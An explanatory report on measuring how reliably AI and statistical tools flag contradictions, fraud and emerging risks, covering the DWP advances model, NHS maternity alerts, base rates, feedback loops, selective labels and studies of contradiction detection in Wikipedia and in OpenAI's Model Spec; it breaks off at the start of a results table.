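# How reliably AI detects contradictions, patterns and emerging risks for institutions

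## What these systems do and how their reliability is measured

Hospitals, welfare agencies, auditors and crisis analysts hold more records than their staff can read, and many use software to choose what a person should look at first. A decision-support system is software that gives a score, an alert or an analysis to the person making a decision. Some are short statistical formulas. Others are machine-learning models, which derive a scoring rule from past cases, or large language models, which are the technology behind chatbots and can process ordinary documents. An alert is any case, passage or event that the system marks for human attention, though the person who checks it may find nothing.

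### Three different tasks

Finding contradictions means finding statements that cannot both be true, such as an operation note that names the left knee and a discharge letter that names the right, or a regulation that demands what a statute forbids. In the second half of 2025, agencies in the US state of Virginia used AI tools to look for contradictions within their regulations and between regulations and statutes, according to the *End of Administration Report* (2026) by the Office of Regulatory Management, which ran the programme. The office counted 335,511 requirements in Virginia's administrative code before its cuts. Checking each one against every other would take about 56 billion comparisons, which is why automating the work is attractive. The office acknowledges that Virginia's regulations often cite only some of the statutes behind them. Where a citation is missing, the tool has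 to search all state and federal law, which takes a very long time and tends to produce false positives (alerts where nothing is wrong). The office reports a 35.7% cut in requirements and savings of $1.4 billion a year, but these figures cover four years of deregulation by all methods and do not show how many of the contradictions flagged by the tools were real.

A different task is to score present cases for a problem that may already exist but that nobody has seen yet, such as a false claim, an infection or a misstatement in a set of accounts. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a machine-learning model that scores the fraud risk of requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the DWP's fairness assessment, describes it as the only machine-learning model that the department then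 had in live service at scale.

A warning of a future event is harder to judge because the record can't show on the day of the alert whether it is right. England's health service began rolling out a Maternity Outcomes Signal System in late 2025. It analyses data that maternity staff already record and issues an alert when harmful events rise above the expected rate. According to NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025), an amber alert represents 95% confidence that the rise is real and a red alert 99%, and the unit must then carry out a safety check within eight working days.

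This example is a borderline case. Digital Health's *AI system to identify unsafe care ‘before it becomes a tragedy’* shows that the government presented the system as part of a turn to AI. However, the system's method is a cumulative sum control chart, which keeps a running total of how far events exceed expectation and signals when the total crosses a limit. Also, unlike a flood or conflict forecast, which concerns an event that has not begun, the system detects a rise that is already under way. Its warning is valuable because further harm would follow if nobody acted.

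### One alert from data to outcome

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes a model that assesses requests for Universal Credit advances. When a claimant asks for an advance to cover bills until the first payment arrives, the model receives the claim data in real time and returns a score, an estimated probability that the request is fraudulent. It learned its scoring rule from the outcomes of past requests.

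Flawed or missing data can cause errors before a system produces a score. Fraudsters misstate their circumstances, so a false request can look like an honest one. If staff wrongly refused certain kinds of people in the past, a model that learns from those refusals can repeat the mistake. In other fields, the data may not exist. PreventionWeb's *Leveraging AI to enhance multi-hazard early warning systems* stresses that AI in hazard warning depends on ground networks, satellites and sensors, which is a particular concern for small island states and the least developed countries.

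The system then issues an alert if the score is above a set threshold. A higher threshold misses more fraud, while a lower one makes staff review more honest requests. The department withholds the model's architecture and the scale of its use, so outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible.

A DWP employee reviews the available information on each request above the threshold and approves or declines it. The employee does not see the score or know that the referral came from the model, and the queue also contains requests from a control group. This should limit automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output with too little checking. It does less to prevent alert fatigue, the decline in attention when many alerts are false or useless, because a reviewer who repeatedly finds nothing may check less carefully regardless of where the referrals come from.

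The department then pays the advance or refuses it. A refused claimant can ask again, and the decision on the main claim is separate. In 2024-25, the median wait was one day for people whom the model flagged and an employee then approved, compared with same-day payment for requests that no fraud control had picked out. The delay is short, but it affects people who asked for an advance because they needed money quickly.

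The last link is the outcome, where the savings are modest. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to Parliament, the department's most senior official (Schofield, 2025) put the direct saving at less than £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reports £4.4 million since May 2022 in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The department paid out £0.8 billion in advances in 2024-25 alone.

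The department also says the model helped in "more than halving" advances fraud. But its estimates of that fraud run from £20 million to £85 million for 2021-22 and from zero to £60 million for 2024-25. These ranges overlap, and other fraud controls were operating in the same years. Schofield argued that the controls together had prevented far more fraud than the direct saving suggests, but conceded that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure what proportion of requests are fraudulent. These figures all predate a further assessment of the model's effectiveness, which the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) sent to Parliament in July 2026.

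Warning services also depend on what happens after the forecast, since even a perfect flood forecast can't save people it doesn't reach. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence for Early Warning Systems* (Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed AI for natural hazards within a four-part framework: knowledge of the risk, forecasting, communication of the warning, and preparation of a response.

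### The measures on 1,000 files

Suppose an institution holds 1,000 files, of which 50 are faulty. A system issues 100 alerts, and 40 of them are right.

| | Faulty files | Sound files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| No alert | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the target is present, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity, which papers on language models call recall, is the share of those cases that the system catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are right, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that get an alert, here 60 out of 950, or 6.3%. Specificity is one minus that rate, or 93.7%.

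Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 60 wrong alerts. A vendor who advertises a false-positive rate of 6% and a reviewer who complains that most alerts are wrong can be describing the same system. Precision also falls as the problem gets rarer, even when sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same. The 95% figure for the amber alert in maternity care is easy to misread in this way. If the alert's limit works as such limits normally do, the figure means that a unit with no real rise would trigger an alert at most 5% of the time, not that 95% of amber alerts mark a real rise.

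Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly, is the least trustworthy measure when problems are rare. The system in the table correctly classifies 40 faulty files and 890 sound ones, so its accuracy is 93%. A system that never issues an alert would miss every faulty file but still have an accuracy of 95%, because it would classify all 950 sound files correctly.

These measures assume that somebody knows which files are faulty, but in practice evaluators often rely on a proxy. The Department for Work and Pensions, which calls precision the "true discovery rate", counts an alert as correct when an employee refuses the advance, so a wrongful refusal makes the model look better. Even by this measure, precision varied between groups. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but their alerts were 0.58 times as likely to end in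 refusal. The department said it would retrain the model.

According to the same assessment, the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at identifying fraudulent advances. This ratio alone does not determine the model's precision, which would be 5.8% if 2% of the sampled requests ended in refusal and 58% if 20% did. It is also unclear how the department built the sample, which combines requests with low and high scores "in equal proportions". If that meant half and half, the ratio could not exceed 2, because half of the sample would have the same rate of fraud as the model's own alerts. Presumably the department drew the same fraction from each group or reweighted the results.

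Estimating the base rate requires a random sample of all cases, flagged or not. DWP does this for Universal Credit as a whole, and the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments at 8.5% of spending in 2025-26. That figure is a share of money, not of claims, and includes honest mistakes. Measuring sensitivity also requires checking cases without an alert, since those include the misses. DWP sends a random sample of low-scoring requests to its employees to look for them. For contradictions in a legal code, someone would have to read the passages the tool didn't flag, or plant known errors and count how many it finds.

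Four more terms describe what a single table cannot show.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random real case scores higher than a random harmless one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The 1,000 files form 47,500 pairs of one faulty and one sound file, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the faulty file scores higher in 42,750 of them. The measure covers every possible threshold, so it is useful for comparing systems but does not show how many false alerts a hospital's nurses will get at the threshold it has chosen.

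Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about one in five of the files it scores at 20% should turn out to be faulty. A system can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every probability from a well-calibrated system would leave its AUROC unchanged but understate each risk by half. Calibration matters when a reviewer reads the score as a probability, or when an institution sets its threshold at a level of risk.

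Lead time is the time from an alert to either the event itself or the point when people would have noticed the problem without the alert. An alert six hours before a patient collapses has a lead time of six hours by the first measure. By the second, if a nurse had already called the doctor an hour before the alert, the alert came too late to add anything.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it now processes. It can happen when an agency redesigns a form, a hospital changes a blood test, or fraudsters switch tactics. A scoring rule that worked last year can then start to miss cases or flag the wrong ones, even if the software hasn't changed. DWP says its policy is to retrain its model when performance drops significantly.

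### Four questions for the evidence

Benchmarks, which are sets of test cases with known answers, can measure whether a system detects what it should, and so can validation on an institution's own records. External validation, a test at a site or in a period that played no part in building the system, is a stronger form of validation because it exposes distribution shift. For forecasts, the usual tool is a backtest, a test on past events that uses only data available before them.

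Measured reliability depends on which cases are tested. NHS England reports that, in a retrospective analysis, its maternity system would have detected signals at East Kent, Shrewsbury and Telford, Leeds, and Nottingham, all of which later had serious incidents. This is encouraging evidence of sensitivity, but a test on places with known serious incidents cannot show how many units without them would also have triggered an alert.

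Detection figures alone cannot establish whether a system is earlier or better than people or simpler methods. A study also needs a baseline on the same cases, such as the time at which staff first acted, an older checklist, or a forecast that next month will look like this month. DWP's figure of 2.9 compares its model with random selection, which is about the weakest baseline available. A short list of rules from experienced fraud investigators would be a harder test.

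Experiments can test how well reviewers respond to alerts by giving them cases with known answers, some with alerts and some without, and making some of the alerts wrong. An institution's log of accepted and dismissed alerts shows what staff did, but usually not whether they were right. How well reviewers respond also matters for human oversight, the arrangements by which people can understand, check, override and stop a system, because a right to override offers little protection if reviewers rarely notice errors.

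The last question is whether outcomes improve, such as fewer deaths, less money lost or fewer people wrongly refused. Randomised trials give the best evidence, because chance decides which patients, wards or offices get the alerts. Before-and-after studies are cheaper, but they mix the effect of the alerts with everything else that changed in the meantime. This makes it hard to credit DWP's model for the fall in advances fraud. Case reports can show how a system failed or helped in one institution, often in more detail than a trial, but not how common that result is. Good detection does not guarantee better outcomes. If the institution's own staff would have found the same 40 faulty files that week anyway, a system with 80% sensitivity changes only the number of sound files they have to open.

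## What statistical theory says about detecting rare and new events

### Base rates and the value of an uncertain alert

In the earlier table, 50 of the 1,000 files were faulty, and that 5% rate is high for most of the problems that institutions look for. Suppose an institution runs the same system, with 80% sensitivity and a 6.3% false-positive rate, on larger archives that still contain only 50 faulty files.

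| Files | Base rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 40 | 628 | 6.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 40 | 6,313 | 0.6% |

The system is as good as before at separating faulty files from sound ones. It issues more false alerts only because it reads more sound files. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

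Here s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate. Precision therefore cannot exceed b × s/f, and s/f is about 12.7 for this system. To keep 40% precision in the largest archive without losing sensitivity, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.06%, roughly a hundredth of its present level.

The table assumes that sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same from one archive to the next, but they may not. For example, faults in a routine archive may be subtler than those in a set of suspicious files, in which case the system would catch fewer than 40.

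Low precision also doesn't make an alert worthless. In the archive of 10,000, a file with an alert is 12 times as likely to be faulty as a file drawn at random. Whether that justifies opening it depends on the stakes. Let B be the benefit of acting on a correct alert and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting on a case with probability p brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × C, so it pays when

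p > C / (B + C)

If C is 1 and B is 19, the threshold is 5%. In the archive of 10,000, opening every flagged file gains 40 × 19 = 760 and costs 628, for a net gain of 132. In the archive of 100,000, the gain is still 760 but the cost is 6,313. To break even there, a correct alert would have to be worth about 158 times the cost of a false one. That is plausible if a five-minute check can prevent a death, but much less so for clerical errors.

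The rule applies to each case separately, and an average can hide differences between cases. The 668 alerts in the middle archive are right 6% of the time overall, but some may have a 30% chance of being right and others 2%. Reviewers would do better to skip those below 5%, but they need calibrated scores to identify them. If a system reports half the true risk for every case, a cut-off at a reported 5% discards all the cases with a true risk between 5% and 10%, which were worth checking.

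B and C are hard to estimate. B covers only what the alert adds to the staff's own work. C includes harm to people outside the institution, such as a benefit claimant who waits an extra day for an advance. The formula also uses the same C for every false alert, although the five-hundredth in a week probably disrupts an overstretched team more than the first.

### Why earlier alerts are usually less precise

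Suppose patients pass through three stages of decline before a collapse, and half of those at each stage recover instead of getting worse. An alert that predicts a collapse will be right 50% of the time at the third stage, 25% at the second and 12.5% at the first. Even a system that identified each stage perfectly could do no better, because the outcome is not yet determined when it issues the alert.

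Detection is also harder in real systems because early signs are faint. In a common textbook model, the scores of real and harmless cases form two bell curves of equal width. For a system with 80% sensitivity and a 6.3% false-positive rate, the centres of the curves are about 2.4 standard deviations apart. If the gap is half as large some hours earlier, a threshold that still catches 80% of real cases will also flag 37% of harmless ones. At a base rate of 5%, precision falls from 40% to 10%.

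Institutions face the same trade-off between early alerts and false ones when they choose a threshold for a single system. If a patient's score climbs from 5% to 60% over a day, a 10% threshold triggers an alert hours before a 40% threshold would, but it also flags every patient whose score peaks at 15% and then falls. The same applies to the two limits in England's maternity system, amber and red. If both use the same running total, amber is triggered first but gives more false alerts.

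This holds when the data stay the same. A new source of information, such as a blood test that detects an infection before the fever starts, can make alerts both earlier and more precise. Comparisons between systems can mislead if their forecasts cover different periods. More patients deteriorate within 48 hours than within six, so a 48-hour forecast has a higher base rate and may have better precision even though its alerts are less specific about timing.

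An early alert can be worth having despite its lower precision. In the three-stage example, acting at the last stage is worthwhile if the benefit of a correct alert exceeds the loss from a false one, while acting at the first stage requires a benefit more than seven times that loss. Early treatment is often cheaper and more effective, so the benefit can be large enough to meet this higher threshold.

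### Contradictions and the number of pairs

A system that looks for contradictions has to consider pairs of passages, and N documents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, use this kind of count to classify questions about document collections. In a collection of 100 documents, finding one fact takes at most 100 checks, one per document, while finding all the contradictions may take 4,950, one per pair. The number of checks grows even faster for questions about groups of three, since 100 documents form 161,700 triples. These are worst cases, and Singhal and colleagues note that prior knowledge or structure in the collection can reduce the work. The next section covers their measurements of how accuracy changes as collections grow.

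Even a very careful checker will issue many false alerts if it has enough pairs of rules to compare. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched for conflicts in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company's AI models should behave. They extracted 405 rules, which form 81,810 pairs. A checker that wrongly flagged one harmless pair in 1,000 would issue about 82 false alerts. Xie and colleagues confirmed five real conflicts. If these were the only ones and the checker found them all, only about 6% of its alerts would be right. At the same false-positive rate, the 56 billion pairs in Virginia's code would produce 56 million false alerts.

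If contradictions increase only in proportion to the number of documents, the base rate falls as the collection grows. Doubling the collection doubles the number of contradictions but roughly quadruples the number of pairs, which halves the base rate.

The figure of 82 is an average for a tool that judges each pair separately. A language model that reads 20 rules at once doesn't do this, and its errors may cluster. For example, one vague definition could lead to dozens of false alerts.

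Developers can avoid most of the comparisons. With retrieval, software fetches the few passages most similar to a given one and checks only those. If it fetches ten passages per rule, 405 rules need at most 4,050 comparisons. Developers can also group the rules. Xie and colleagues first separated them by level of authority, because the Model Spec determines which level prevails in a conflict. By their counts of rules at each level, this leaves 27,589 pairs. They then grouped the rules by topic into 32 units of five to 26 rules. A unit of 26 contains 325 pairs, so the 32 units contain at most 10,400.

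Claude Opus 5, a language model that Anthropic released in 2026, read each unit five times and reported 13 conflicts. Two reviewers confirmed five of them. The other eight were errors, so most of the alerts were wrong even though the false-positive rate across all 81,810 pairs was about 0.01%.

Each shortcut depends on an assumption about where contradictions lie. When Xie and colleagues grouped the rules by document section instead, they found only the one conflict of five whose two rules were in the same section. Separating levels of authority makes sense for the Model Spec, but in Virginia it would have discarded conflicts between regulations and statutes, which the agencies were looking for. Because checking every pair was impractical, nobody knows how many conflicts the discarded pairs contained.

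Retrieval has trouble finding rules that conflict without resembling each other. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), a paper on rules for AI-written code, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with a set of existing rules and a new one about preserving data types. The new rule conflicted with an existing rule on invalid input but shared none of its vocabulary. Neither model named the existing rule in any of five attempts, even though both had been given it. The test covered only one conflict, so it doesn't establish a general miss rate. A search by shared words would probably have discarded the pair before any model read it.

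Some contradictions appear only when three or more statements are considered together. For example, one witness may say the phone call came before the meeting, another that the meeting came before the payment, and a third that the payment came before the phone call. Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three can't be true.

### Shifted data and events without precedent

All these calculations assume that a system meets the same mix of cases as the one on which someone measured it. Suppose that fraudsters invent a method that soon accounts for a quarter of all false claims, and that a system catches 80% of the old kind but 10% of the new. Its overall sensitivity is then

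0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 10% = 62.5%

The institution may notice only that it gets fewer alerts, which looks the same as a fall in fraud.

A change in the base rate alone is easy to correct. If the rate drops from 5% to 0.5%, Bayes' rule converts an old probability of 40% into a new one of 6%, and the ranking of the cases stays the same. A change in how the signs relate to the outcome is harder to correct, because the developers need new cases with known outcomes to estimate the new relationship.

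Moving a system to another institution can cause this kind of change. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a paper on models that predict the course of a disease, lists differences between institutions in coding practice and care pathways among the recurring causes of failure. It also warns that a single-number forecast can hide that the model has gone beyond its data. For example, a predicted risk of 12% looks the same whether the training records include thousands of similar patients or none.

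For an event that has never occurred in the data, statisticians use the rule of three to bound its rate. If n independent cases contain no instance, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. The fault rate could therefore be as high as 0.3% after a thousand files with no faults, and the chance of a certain type of crisis could be about 6% a year after fifty years without one.

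The rule of three assumes that conditions stay the same, which is doubtful over 50 years of politics or finance. Forecasters also can't use past data to choose between two models that make the same predictions for every past case but different predictions for a new one. For that, they need knowledge from elsewhere, such as the laws of physics or a tested account of how bank runs spread. The section on backtests describes an experiment on hurricane forecasts that tests this limit directly.

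Software can still detect some new events. A new fraud may have familiar features, such as one bank account behind many claims. The control chart in England's maternity units counts harmful outcomes whatever their cause, so it can signal a new kind of failure, though only after the harm has begun. Other systems flag any case that differs from past cases, but most unusual cases are harmless, so an institution that investigates all of them faces the problem of low base rates again.

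### Alerts that change what they predict

Now suppose the 1,000 files are hospital patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate under ordinary care. The system flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 50. Nurses give the flagged patients extra attention and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The records then contain ten deteriorations among the 100 flagged patients, so precision appears to be 10% instead of 40%. They also contain the ten deteriorations that the system missed, so sensitivity appears to be 50% instead of 80%. If the nurses had prevented all 40, both figures would be zero.

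Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) pointed out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that outcomes in later data may change when staff respond to predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named the general phenomenon in *Performative Prediction*, calling a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. That influence is often the whole purpose of the prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of US school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them.

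Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated hospital prediction models whose real performance stayed constant while staff treated a growing share of flagged patients. When the probability of treatment had risen by 16 percentage points, recorded sensitivity differed from its true value by about 40%, and recorded precision by about 65%. A hospital that trusted these numbers might retrain or abandon a system that was working.

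Ansari and colleagues also derive corrections. Their formula for precision amounts to

true precision = recorded precision + (fall in the outcome rate due to the system) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example, the nurses prevented 30 cases among 1,000 patients, a fall of 3 percentage points, and the system flagged 10% of patients. This gives 10% + 3%/10% = 40%, the right answer. The 3-point fall is hard to estimate in practice because evaluators must rely on records in which sicker patients tend to get more of the treatment, and they can't test whether they have allowed for every difference. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes, with one prediction per patient.

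A hospital could avoid these assumptions by withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding them may put those patients at risk once staff have come to rely on the system.

Poor figures after a launch do not prove that a system works either. If a system flags 100 patients, only ten of whom were ever in danger, and nobody on the ward acts on its alerts, it also has a precision of 10%. Distinguishing this system from one whose alerts prevented harm requires an estimate of what would have happened without the alerts.

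#### Predictions that bring about the outcome

A prediction can also cause the event it forecasts. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a lender charges a higher interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default, and the extra cost pushes the applicant into default.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a more dangerous hypothetical case. A hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. When developers retrain the model on such cases, its prediction for similar patients falls to 0%. Better machines might have saved some of these patients, but the new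 data can't show this because none of them received the treatment.

Standard monitoring may rate such a system highly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that used to give radiotherapy to all its terminally ill patients and now gives it only to those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though they would benefit most from it because their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

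An invented example shows the effect on AUROC. Suppose a centre gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. A model that scores patients by tumour growth alone has an AUROC of 0.60. If the centre then stops treating the second group and only 20 of them survive, 20 more patients die, but the AUROC rises to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the groups.

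van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that AUROC can't fall in this setting if the treatment helps every group and goes only to patients with a good predicted outcome. They also prove a result about calibration. If a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment makes no difference. Stable calibration, which sounds reassuring, can therefore mean that the model is useless for deciding on treatment.

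Their proofs cover a deliberately simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. They don't show how common such harmful predictions are. But they do establish that a good AUROC after launch is no evidence of benefit, and that evaluators also need to look at treatments and outcomes.

#### What happens when developers retrain

Retraining on new data is the usual response to distribution shift, but it can go wrong when the system itself caused the shift. Suppose a ward gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk is above 20%. A group at 40% risk gets the care, and only 10% of them deteriorate. The retrained model scores such patients at 10%, the ward stops the extra care, and their risk returns to 40%. The next round of training starts the cycle again.

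Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining converges if the model has little influence on the data. At the point of convergence, which they call performative stability, predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that follow from acting on them. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) extends the analysis to models with strong influence. He assumes that some part of the target, such as a product's intrinsic quality, doesn't depend on the model, and argues that retraining tends towards that part.

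Predictions can be stable even when the outcome is bad. The ECMO model in the earlier example settles on predicting a survival rate of 0%, which is perfectly calibrated as long as the hospital keeps withholding the machine.

### Outcomes known only for investigated cases

Unlike the records discussed so far, records often lack outcomes for some people or cases. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains that a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge grants bail. Similarly, an auditor learns whether a file is faulty only by opening it. Earlier decisions therefore determine which outcomes are known, so the cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

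Checking only flagged files can make a system appear to miss nothing. Suppose auditors open only the 100 flagged files out of 1,000 and find 40 faulty ones. Every fault they know of had an alert, so the recorded sensitivity is 100%. The ten faulty files they didn't open are recorded as clean. If developers then train the next version on these records, it learns to treat similar files as clean.

Auditors could open a random sample of the unflagged files, much as DWP does with low-scoring requests, but rare misses are hard to find that way. If they open 90 of the 900, they can expect to find one of the ten faults, and about a third of the time they will find none. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 90 is still consistent with up to about 30 missed faults among the 900. An institution that wants a precise figure for sensitivity has to open far more files, almost all of which will be sound.

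In courts, a random sample would mean releasing defendants whom judges want to detain, so *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes an alternative called contraction, which uses differences in how lenient judges are. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The evaluators take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and have the model pick ten to detain. They then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 whom the strict judge released. The comparison is fair only if the two judges received similar defendants, and it provides no information about people whom even the lenient judge detained.

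Ordinary statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples are often not enough. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that they can fail even when the records contain every factor that influenced the decisions. One reason is that if auditors have never opened a certain type of file, reweighting the files they have opened cannot reveal what it contains. The paper proposes filling some of the gaps with the decisions on which experts consistently agree, but this works only as well as the experts' shared judgement.

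In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) discusses work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that clarifies the usual shortcuts and adds more rigorous estimates, with a demonstration on criminal-justice data. According to D'Amour, the underlying obstacle is that the evaluation data come from the decision process the AI system is supposed to improve.

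## Tests of AI on finding contradictions and errors in documents

When there are no known outcomes to check a system's findings against, testers can use documents whose errors they already know. Some collect errors that people found in real documents. Others plant errors in sound documents, which takes less work and gives an exact count, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

### From a document to an alert

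Software that looks for contradictions typically splits a text into short claims, searches for passages that might conflict with each one, compares them in context, and shows a reviewer any conflict along with the evidence. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer, which gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29. A search for other passages about Costa finds his own article, which gives his birth date as 27 February 1902, so he was 33 or 34 that year. A reviewer who sees both passages can confirm the conflict in seconds.

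Each step can go wrong. Splitting can remove the context that makes a claim true, such as the year a population figure applies to. When Semnani and colleagues built a benchmark from Wikipedia claims, their annotators checked whether each of 1,880 candidate claims matched its source paragraph, and only 955 did. The failure rate for ordinary claims is probably lower, because a language model had already picked out these candidates as possible contradictions, and a garbled claim is likely to contradict something.

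If the search misses the relevant passage, the later steps can't find the error. If it returns too many similar passages, the comparison step has to separate real conflicts from apparent ones. For example, one Wikipedia article has a Jonathan Browning of the gunmaking family born in 1859, and another has a gunmaker of the same name born in 1805, but the first is the son of the second. One article values New York's 5-cent subway fare of 1904 at $2 in 2023 money and another at $1.70, a difference that rounding can explain. Semnani and colleagues found that all the systems they tested often confused people or things with the same name.

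### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Semnani and colleagues' system, CLAIRE, alternates between searching and comparing, so that a detail in one passage can guide the next search. It also has a function that explains technical terms and another that tells apart people or places with the same name. It scores each claim from 0 to 1 for how likely the claim is to conflict with something else in Wikipedia. The main tests used GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024.

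In the most realistic test, Semnani and colleagues drew 700 random claims from a snapshot of the English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE issued 44 alerts, and people confirmed 23 of them. This precision of 52% is good for a problem that affects only a few per cent of claims. The other 21 alerts imply a false-positive rate of about 3%.

The test can't measure what share of contradictions CLAIRE catches, because nobody searched by hand for contradictions among the 656 claims it didn't flag. Semnani and colleagues conclude that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another one, since any contradictions CLAIRE missed would raise the figure. But the sample is small, and their 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, so 1.6% is a safer minimum.

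#### Why the benchmark score looks worse

Semnani and colleagues also built WikiCollide, a benchmark of 955 claims that people labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia. On the half used for testing, CLAIRE's AUROC was 75.1%, which seems much weaker than the result on random claims.

How the claims were selected explains at least part of the difference. A simpler AI system screened 89,300 claims for the benchmark and discarded those for which it found no conflicting evidence. This removed most of the easy consistent claims, and the remaining claims look like contradictions even when they aren't. The test is therefore harder than ordinary use in this respect, but it may be easier in another, because it excludes any contradictions the simpler system missed.

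CLAIRE's AUROC was only slightly higher than that of simpler methods. A system that searched once and then made a single comparison scored 73.0%, and one that compared the claim with each passage separately scored 72.2%. Both scored slightly higher than CLAIRE on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. Each figure comes from a single run on 478 claims, so the differences are too small to show which method is better.

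Semnani and colleagues found a larger difference between language models. On the other half of the benchmark, CLAIRE was about as accurate with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, as with GPT-4o (76.3% against 76.5%), but its AUROC was 68.1% with o3-mini and 80.9% with GPT-4o. With o3-mini, most scores were close to 0 or 1, so they were of little use to a reviewer deciding which alerts to open first. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and these figures shouldn't be applied to current ones.

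#### Editors with and without the tool

Eight experienced Wikipedia editors tried CLAIRE as a browser extension that highlights suspect claims. Each spent 30 minutes on one article with the extension and 30 minutes on another without it, using any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE.

This is the only test in this section that measures how much the software adds to people's own work, and the comparison is fair because the editors could use other AI tools in the control task. However, Semnani and colleagues chose the articles from a pool of ten that they knew each contained several inconsistencies, so editors would spend more of their time on false alerts when checking a typical article. One editor was impressed to see 126 inconsistencies highlighted within a few minutes, but if precision were 52%, as on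 the random claims, about 60 would be false. Others complained of false alerts and slow processing.

Seven of the eight editors also said the tool made them more confident in identifying inconsistencies. Their confidence is a poor measure of accuracy, since a reviewer who accepts wrong alerts may also feel more confident.

### Conflicts between rules

Rules are harder to compare than facts because they come with exceptions, examples and conditions. The search for conflicts in OpenAI's Model Spec, mentioned in the previous section, is the clearest test of how to deal with this. Xie and colleagues applied their system, VeriSpec, to the version from 18 August 2026.

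VeriSpec first turns each principle into a rule with a condition and a requirement, and attaches the examples, exceptions and definitions that affect its meaning. The rules stay in ordinary English. Translating them into formal logic would let a conventional program check them, but it tends to lose distinctions such as the one between "should" and "must".

Xie and colleagues define two rules at the same level of authority as conflicting if there is a possible situation in which both apply and no response can satisfy both, even after all the attached context is taken into account. For example, one rule requires an AI model asked to transform a text to leave everything else in it unchanged, and another requires code meant for use to run without syntax errors. Suppose a user submits broken code, asks for explanatory comments within it, and wants only the code back. The model can't make the code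 run without changing something the user didn't ask it to change.

#### What changed when the model had to prove each conflict

Xie and colleagues compared six ways of asking Claude Opus 5 to find conflicts in a document, trying each five times. Two gave the model the whole document, and two gave it one section at a time, either in the original wording or as extracted rules. The last two gave it the same 32 groups of related rules and differed only in the request. With the plain request, the model had to list conflicting pairs and explain them in its own words. With VeriSpec's request, it had to give a concrete situation, an argument that no response could satisfy both rules, and an explanation of why the surrounding context didn't resolve the conflict.

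| Material and request | Alerts | Confirmed | Precision | Model cost | Model cost per confirmed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
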